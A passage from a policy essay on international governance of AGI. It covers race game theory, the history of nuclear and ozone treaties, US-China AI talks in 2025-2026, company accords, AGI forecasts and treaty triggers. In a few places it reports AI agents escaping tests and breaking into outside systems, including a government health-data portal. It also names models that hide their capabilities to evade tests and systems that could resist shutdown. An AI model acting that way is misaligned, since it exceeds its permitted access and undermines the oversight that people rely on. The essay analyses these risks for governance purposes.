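A needs to be more than 20% sure of B when pL is 5, more than 50% sure when it is 2, and more than 80% sure when it is 1.25. Inspections can raise q, A's confidence in B, so better verification makes agreement possible between states that are less afraid.

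Both states have to believe in the danger, though. If B thinks pL is only 0.5, B will race whatever A does. A will then race too, even if A thinks pL is 5.

Penalties can make up for some lack of fear or trust. If other countries impose a penalty F on any state that races, holding back is better when q × pL + F > 1, so a penalty above 1 would be enough even for a state that saw no danger.

The model assumes that a second racer adds no risk, but competition may make developers careless. If the second racer increased the expected loss by more than 1, a state would do better to hold back even if the other raced. The model also has states choose only once, whereas real governments choose repeatedly and can respond to a violation by resuming their own work. That helps them cooperate, unless the violator can win before anyone responds.

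### The Baruch Plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. A UN commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

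Part of the problem was the order of the steps. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check anyone else. In the model's terms, each government feared a period in which it held back while the other raced. Stalin also wanted the bomb and already had a programme to build it, so distrust was not the only obstacle.

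A freeze on AGI would preserve the current American lead, and China might object to it for much the same reason the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded by asking less of the leading states. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The others agreed not to acquire the bomb and could get help with civilian nuclear energy in return. Many also had a nuclear-armed ally that had promised to defend them. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today.

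An AGI treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could stop other countries from joining the race, which Washington and Beijing might both like, but it would not stop the two from racing each other. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building up their arsenals for years after signing the nuclear treaty.

The Montreal Protocol did limit the leading producers, but the costs and benefits were unusually favourable. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of about $21 billion. Even if no other country cut ozone-damaging chemicals, the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion in benefits by cutting its own. So it had good reason to act even if others didn't, unlike a state in the race model.

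The chemical industry's interests also changed. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation but supported international limits by 1986, partly because it could expect to sell the substitutes. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for it. China and India joined after the fund was set up.

A treaty on AGI would currently have few of these advantages. Governments have no agreed estimate of the danger, and the companies that would have to stop developing AGI are investing heavily in it. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and payments to poorer countries would be easier to copy, but they were used with governments that already believed the scientists.

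### Words and commitments in 2025 and 2026

The table separates what governments and companies said about governing AI from the duties they accepted.

| Date | Step | Resulting duty |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to July 2026 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries sign its founding agreement | Members set up an organisation that Chinese officials describe as a platform for cooperation |
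| July 2026 | An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* | None |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | None by law, though Anthropic makes a promise of its own |
| 22 and 23 September | Leaders speak at the UN, and AI executives brief the Security Council | None |
| 25 September | The White House announces a US-China dialogue and an incident channel | A political promise to keep talking |
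| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary audits and internal controls |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss human control of military AI | None in writing |
| By November | National and company leaders sign the Paris Call for AI Security | Support for shared principles |
| November | António Guterres asks states at the Bridgetown summit to start talks | None |

Governments and companies paid far more attention to AI in these months than before. But none of the steps they took requires anyone to stop a training run or let a foreign inspector into a data centre.

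### What Washington and Beijing want

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to watch. The same week, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These statements are consistent if he wants each country to make its own rules, perhaps with a few understandings between the US and China, but they make his support for a UN agency unlikely.

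The administration also wants to stay ahead. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and lead American official in the AI talks, said American companies' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. Three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

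Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state media article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). China also wants to involve more countries, through the UN and its own new organisation. Beijing gives up little by taking these positions at present, because most poorer countries want access to AI, which China can offer, and global limits would restrict the leading American companies at least as much as their Chinese competitors.

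On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry said that American limits on chips and remote computing were an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, the Hong Kong outlet HK01 reports. In the model, such rules make Beijing less likely to expect American restraint. Washington could reply that the rules slow a rival that might not show restraint either.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says both sides keep competing because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he suggests that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

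### The US-China dialogue

The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). But the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which it said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also announced a channel for the U.S. and China to warn each other about serious AI incidents. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what information the two governments would share.

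The channel's usefulness depends on these details. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by VOA, expects both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. A channel between two governments would still leave out others, such as Australia, which said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal.

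Beijing seems to want something more exact than a telephone line. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social-media account linked to Chinese state media, lists three aims for the next session:

- a shared way to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens to a side that doesn't report them
- a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice

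Bessent's stated aims overlap with the first two. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes a November speech in which he said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods would help inspectors later, but a government can exchange them and keep racing to develop AI.

The next session was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. No public report from the following week shows that it took place.

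Even if it did, the dialogue depends on the wider relationship, because it grew out of the two countries' trade talks. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. In November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, while Beijing postponed for another two months a ban on US-bound exports of minerals used in chips and weapons (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). A tariff dispute could therefore interrupt the AI talks, though having the same negotiators handle both issues also gives each side more to bargain with.

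The understanding on military AI shows how little a spoken agreement can settle. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance.

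Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises may prevent a terrible mistake, and they are fairly easy to make because generals already want to control their own weapons. A promise to stop developing AGI would be much harder to make because it would mean giving up a possible advantage.

### What the companies would accept

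AI companies play a version of the same game, and several of their leaders ask for everyone to slow down together.

Amodei's September essay proposed outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei and Altman then briefed the Security Council with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. According to Aguirre, they asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

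The heads of Nvidia and Meta, by contrast, want to press ahead at full speed, according to the Brussels Times. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so a slower race would reduce its sales. Opinions can also differ within a company. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

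The White House accord includes some specific commitments. After meeting officials on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

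The accord's dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, and its controls are supposed to stop models from accessing outside systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord has no legal force. It also doesn't cover Chinese developers, so it gives American companies no assurance about their foreign rivals.

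Companies and governments can also each wait for the other to act. Amodei wants governments to help coordinate the pace of AI. Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack and that AI companies could slow down at any time, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Any company can indeed slow down by itself, but if several agreed to do it together, they might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to restrict supply by agreement. A law that applied to all of them would solve that problem.

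A company may also lose less in a catastrophe than a state would. If an accident caused $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $1 trillion could lose at most its own value, so L is smaller for its shareholders than for the country. Strict liability would not close this gap, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the rest. Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, therefore wants executives to face criminal liability if their systems cause significant harm. Executives would also die in an extinction, but those who think one is very unlikely may be deterred more by the threat of prison.

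### What middle powers could do

Countries that cannot build the most advanced AI can still affect the race through F, the penalty they impose on those who race. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted companies to accept its principles before entering a market, dpa-AFX reports.

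Governments could give a declaration consequences by making compliance a condition of access to their markets. The EU could build on its AI Act, which already lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw a model. If several large markets applied the same conditions, developers would find them harder to ignore.

The penalty would add to any fear a government already has, so it would not have to stop the race by itself. Suppose a government thinks pL is 1.5 and puts q, the chance that its rival will hold back, at 0.5. Then q × pL is 0.75, and a penalty above 0.25 would change its choice. For a government that sees no danger, the penalty would have to be above 1, which is more than it expects to gain by racing. Market rules are therefore most useful against a government that is already worried.

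Trade restrictions hurt the countries that impose them. A country that shut out American models would lose access to some of the best ones and might face American tariffs. The Netherlands could restrict sales of ASML's chipmaking machines, but the most advanced machines use a light source that ASML's American subsidiary makes in San Diego, so the United States could restrict exports of the light source in return.

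Middle powers do not all want the same thing, either. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries. Governments that agree it should spread faster may prefer cheap models to a boycott. A benefit-sharing scheme could persuade some of them, as the ozone fund persuaded China and India.

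California has a different kind of leverage, because several leading developers are based there. Jerry McNerney, a state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that his state could try cooperation while the federal government moved slowly. The US Constitution bars California from making a treaty with China, but the state can require its companies to report incidents, which would supply some of the information an incident channel needs.

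In Bridgetown, Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing "a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The Brussels Times adds that he wanted the framework by next year, with independent oversight. Talks would let middle powers agree on common market conditions even if the United States stayed away. But Guterres, the proposal's main advocate, leaves office at the end of December. For this reason, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical.

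### What would show that they meant it

A promise is better evidence of willingness if a government that secretly planned to race would be reluctant to make it. Such a government could call for human control with almost no risk to its plans, but it would take a big risk by letting a rival's inspectors count the chips in its largest data centre, because they might notice what it was doing.

The order of the steps matters as much as it did in 1946. The United States and China could each open up one large data centre on the same day, then two, then ten. If they divided the process into ten equal steps, a state cheated at one step would lose only about a tenth of what it would lose by giving up everything at once. This works as long as no single step lets the cheater win outright, so they would have to start well before either was close to AGI.

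The United States could also offer to relax its rules on remote access to chips if China registered the chips that Chinese companies already had. The United States would give up some control over China's computing power, and China would reveal how much it has.

Governments could start reporting incidents to each other sooner. The next time an American company's agents escape from a test and break into foreign computers, the US government could warn Beijing within a day or two, before journalists find out. China could do the same when a Chinese model is involved. A warning from either government would show that it took the danger seriously, because governments rarely volunteer embarrassing news to a rival.

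Companies could publish their auditors' findings and let the auditors delay a release. They could also make their offers to pause together more precise. Demis Hassabis has offered to support a pause if others joined, but he risks little by offering while nobody expects them to join. The offer would mean more if he named the companies that must join, the size of the training runs it would cover and the checks that would satisfy him, because his rivals would then have specific terms they could accept.

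Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an "action plan" for relations between their countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If the plan includes written rules for the incident channel that define an incident and set a deadline for reporting one, each government will at least be able to tell when the other has broken them.

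## Could an institution be ready in time, and what would trigger it?

Two governments could write rules for an incident channel in a few months. An organisation with inspectors usually takes years to set up, and forecasters disagree about how many years are left before AGI.

### How long earlier institutions took

| Body | First proposal | Agreed text | Start of work | Time taken | Powers at the start |
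|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months | Inspection only where a state had agreed to it |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 1968 | September 1992 | April 1997 | About 29 years | Inspection of declared sites, and of others at a member's request |
| New START inspections (United States and Russia) | April 2009 | April 2010 | April 2011 | 2 years | Up to 18 inspections a year on each side |
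| UN Scientific Panel on AI | September 2024 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 17 months | Reports only |

The nuclear agency took longer to gain broad inspection powers than its founding date suggests. President Eisenhower proposed it in a speech in 1953, but states without nuclear weapons had no general duty to accept inspection of all their nuclear material until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Diplomats in Geneva began discussing chemical weapons in 1968 and formed a working group in 1980. After they agreed on a treaty text, more than four years passed before enough countries ratified it.

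New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, shows that two rivals can have inspectors at work within two years. But American and Russian negotiators had an earlier treaty to copy and long experience of inspecting each other's missiles, and nobody has comparable experience with AI.

The UN's Scientific Panel was set up quickly because it imposed no duties on anyone. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended the panel, took longer to set up. By its own account, it was first proposed in 2020, but it did not form until October 2023.

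When Glenn estimated that an AGI treaty and its enforcement system might take ten or twenty years or more, he also thought AGI was probably ten years away, which left time to revise the rules repeatedly. In his May 2026 slides for the UNCPGA, he wrote that AGI able to rewrite its own code could arrive in two to five years, between 2028 and 2031. If this estimate and his treaty estimate are both right, a governance system that governments started building today would come at least five years too late.

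### When forecasters expect AGI

The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts when AI will automate software engineering. It defines this milestone, the "Automated Coder", as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

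In August, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier. It also made clear that they are based on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasts therefore show how little time governments might have if they do nothing, rather than the most likely date.

The group's simplest model uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo puts it at 2 today, expects an Automated Coder at about 20, and assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. The number of doublings still needed is

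log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2,

which takes about 21 months and gives May 2028. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift. Starting there adds less than two years. The assumption that doubling continues at the same rate matters more, and nobody can check it in advance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, based on a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) who answered in April and May. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, is earlier than the AI Futures Project's dates. The median date for general AI falls between the AI Futures Project's dates and the panel's. The general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be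 devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires one system to pass several tests, including one involving robotics and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than April's mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI, which passes a few set tests | September 2027 | None |
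| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI, including robotics | November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, with a middle half from 2039 to 2065 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 | The same |

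Some of the 20-year gap comes from the definitions. An AI could replace programmers long before it outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and managers at an affordable price. But the forecasters also disagree about the speed of progress, and the group that expects slower progress has recently underestimated it. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

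METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete used to be the main evidence for such forecasts. It is no longer enough to determine a date, because nobody knows what task length would amount to automating software engineering, and forecasters get very different dates from the same data depending on whether they expect the trend to accelerate.

Forecasts also change with the news, so a government that waits for them to settle could still be waiting when AGI arrives. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was June 2033, and over the next twelve months it moved more than two and a half years closer. Nearly all the individual forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

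### Which designs fit a short or a long forecast

| Design | If AGI arrives by the end of 2028 | If AGI arrives around 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel and registry of new chips | Feasible if the United States and China start now | Feasible, with time to improve the checks |
| Joint project among a few allies | Barely, on Intelsat's two-year timetable | Feasible, if companies have not gone too far ahead |
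| Ban above a compute limit | Only as a US-China deal with intrusive inspections | Feasible, if members can keep lowering the limit |
| Certification backed by trade penalties | Too slow, though a few regulators could agree on common tests | Feasible |
| UN agency that certifies licences | Too slow | Feasible even if it takes 20 years, provided talks begin by about 2030 |
| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | Available, but with vague red lines | Time to agree on red lines and inspections |

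The forecasts in between are the most awkward. If leaders proposed an agency in December 2026 and built it as fast as the nuclear agency, it would open in July 2030, four months before the Metaculus median forecast for general AI. It would still have to hire inspectors and learn the work.

Long forecasts do not make it safe to wait, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a rough chance of

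0.8 × 0.25 = 20%

that AGI arrives within 13 years, which is near the lower end of Glenn's estimate for building the institutions.

### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

A rule for AGI also needs a test of when it applies. A dispute in September 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed how hard that test would be to write.

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the foundation published its results for 458 human participants, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt" (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). The best AI models at the time scored below 1%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18% (ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*).

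A few months later, on 3 September, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The score also depended on the amount of computing, and was 38.6% with the standard harness at medium effort. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

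If a treaty had defined AGI as any system that scored above 90%, Astra would have qualified with one harness and fallen well short with the other, although the model was the same. The treaty would have had to specify the harness, the effort and who ran the test. A developer trying to avoid the rule would ask for the harness that gave the lower score.

People also disagreed about what the score meant. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that when people look back to see when AGI was created, "it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Three days later, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplied the chips, declared that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage (Diario TI, *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca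 la llegada*, 2026). In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Consistent with its earlier statement, ARC Prize agreed that the score did not prove AGI, because its games are closed and follow fixed rules. An easy test can show that a system lacks general intelligence, but not that the system has it. A legal trigger needs a test that a system passes only if the rule should apply to it, and nobody has such a test for AGI.

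OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, would be more relevant to this definition, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave no GDPval score for Astra.

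Companies now gain publicity by claiming to have reached AGI. If reaching AGI triggered inspections, they would have good reason to deny it, so a developer should not decide alone whether its system qualifies as AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft faced a similar problem in their business contract, and in October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

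### Three stages of AGI

The UNCPGA panel's broad definition, based only on performance across many cognitive tasks, is even easier to meet. Glenn has since used it as the first of three stages:

- **Early AGI** fits the panel's definition, and Glenn notes that some people think it already exists.
- **Middle AGI** can rewrite its own code and keep improving itself. Without regulation, people might be unable to turn it off.
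- **Later AGI** is becoming a superintelligence beyond human control.

A rule that took effect at early AGI might already cover products on sale, while one that waited for middle AGI might apply only when the system could resist it. Glenn's slides also list four conditions from the head of Microsoft AI for shutting a system down: without people, it can improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously. Requiring all four would avoid false alarms, but it would let a system that met three keep running while it developed the fourth.

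### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | When it fires | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Use better algorithms or more computing after training |
| Capability in tests | After training, often before release | Submit a weaker set-up, or a model that hides what it can do |
| Autonomy | During tests or use | Have a person approve each step without really checking it |
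| Automated AI research | During work inside the company, before the next model exists | Report low figures or keep people formally in charge |

A trigger based on compute gives the earliest warning, but it also catches harmless models and becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Capability and autonomy are closer to the danger, but inspectors can measure them only once the system exists. The conditional treaty relies on evidence of capability and autonomy, since its auditors examine models during training.

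Automated AI research may be the most important thing to watch, because it could lead quickly from early to middle AGI, but it is hard to measure. The AI Futures Project cites an Anthropic survey in which staff estimated, on average, that AI made people four times as productive. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A rule triggered by a doubling of speed would have taken effect under the survey's figure but not under the study's. The Automated Coder milestone would be no easier to use in law, because a regulator cannot observe whom a company would rather lay off.

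Several triggers together would be harder to evade. For example, high compute could require a developer to notify a regulator, dangerous test results could require a licence, and heavy use of AI in AI research could bring in inspectors with the power to order a pause. If each trigger missed a dangerous system 30% of the time, and the misses were independent, all three would miss it only

0.3³ = 2.7%

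of the time. A secret laboratory would evade all three at once, though, so the real figure would be higher.

### Ways to save time

A framework convention, perhaps like the one António Guterres called for in Bridgetown, lets governments agree on general aims before binding limits. How quickly the limits follow depends on how much governments want them. States agreed on the Montreal Protocol two and a half years after signing the framework convention on the ozone layer, partly because scientists had since reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Kyoto Protocol's targets became binding nearly 13 years after the framework convention on climate change.

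Provisional application means that states start to follow a treaty before it formally takes effect. States applied the 1947 world trade agreement this way for 47 years. Syria also applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally when it joined in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Inspectors reached Damascus about two weeks before the treaty formally bound Syria. But a government can usually end provisional application by announcing that it will not ratify the treaty.

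A small founding group saves time because fewer governments have to agree and ratify. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, by contrast, cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and 30 years after it opened for signature, several, including the United States and China, still have not. A preparatory commission nevertheless built a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions. An AGI treaty could likewise set up a technical team at once to count chips and develop tests. But the test-ban commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected site until its treaty takes effect, and an AGI team might have the same problem.

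Governments could also agree on powers now and use them only after a defined event, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a mechanism like this. If a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so no country could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in 2025. Russia and China rejected the result, which shows that an automatic decision still needs countries willing to carry it out.

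For AGI, the same method could require members to pause their largest training runs after a serious incident unless they all agreed to continue. The pause would have to work quickly. Forecasters on Metaculus expect about 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, with a range from about 8 months to almost 10 years. If governments waited for weakly general AI to start negotiating, they might have time to agree on a treaty like New START, but probably not to set up a new agency.

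### The case against acting too early

Governments that hurry may choose the wrong rule. In the spring of 2026, a high score on ARC-AGI-3 might have looked like a sensible definition of AGI, but by September even the people who ran the test said a high score was not enough. Once a treaty sets a numerical threshold, changing it may require every member's consent.

False alarms also reduce trust. In 1976, the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare nerve disorder. If governments restricted AI because AGI seemed close, and AGI then took another 20 years to arrive, people would have gone without useful products and would be less likely to believe the next warning. An agency with no AGI to supervise might also start regulating ordinary software to justify its budget.

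A rushed treaty can be weak as well as premature. In one of Glenn's scenarios, governments hurriedly write an AGI treaty with no enforcement powers. Leaders could then claim to have dealt with the problem while companies carried on as before.

These arguments are stronger against early bans than against early preparation. Training inspectors, counting chips and agreeing on how to report incidents would cost relatively little even if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, and none of them requires a definition of AGI. Glenn also raises the possibility of a trial in a single field, such as health, which would let governments find faults in their procedures before relying on them for AGI. A treaty with stricter rules could expire after five years unless its members renewed it. That would make mistakes easier to correct but would also let a leading state end a treaty that worked.
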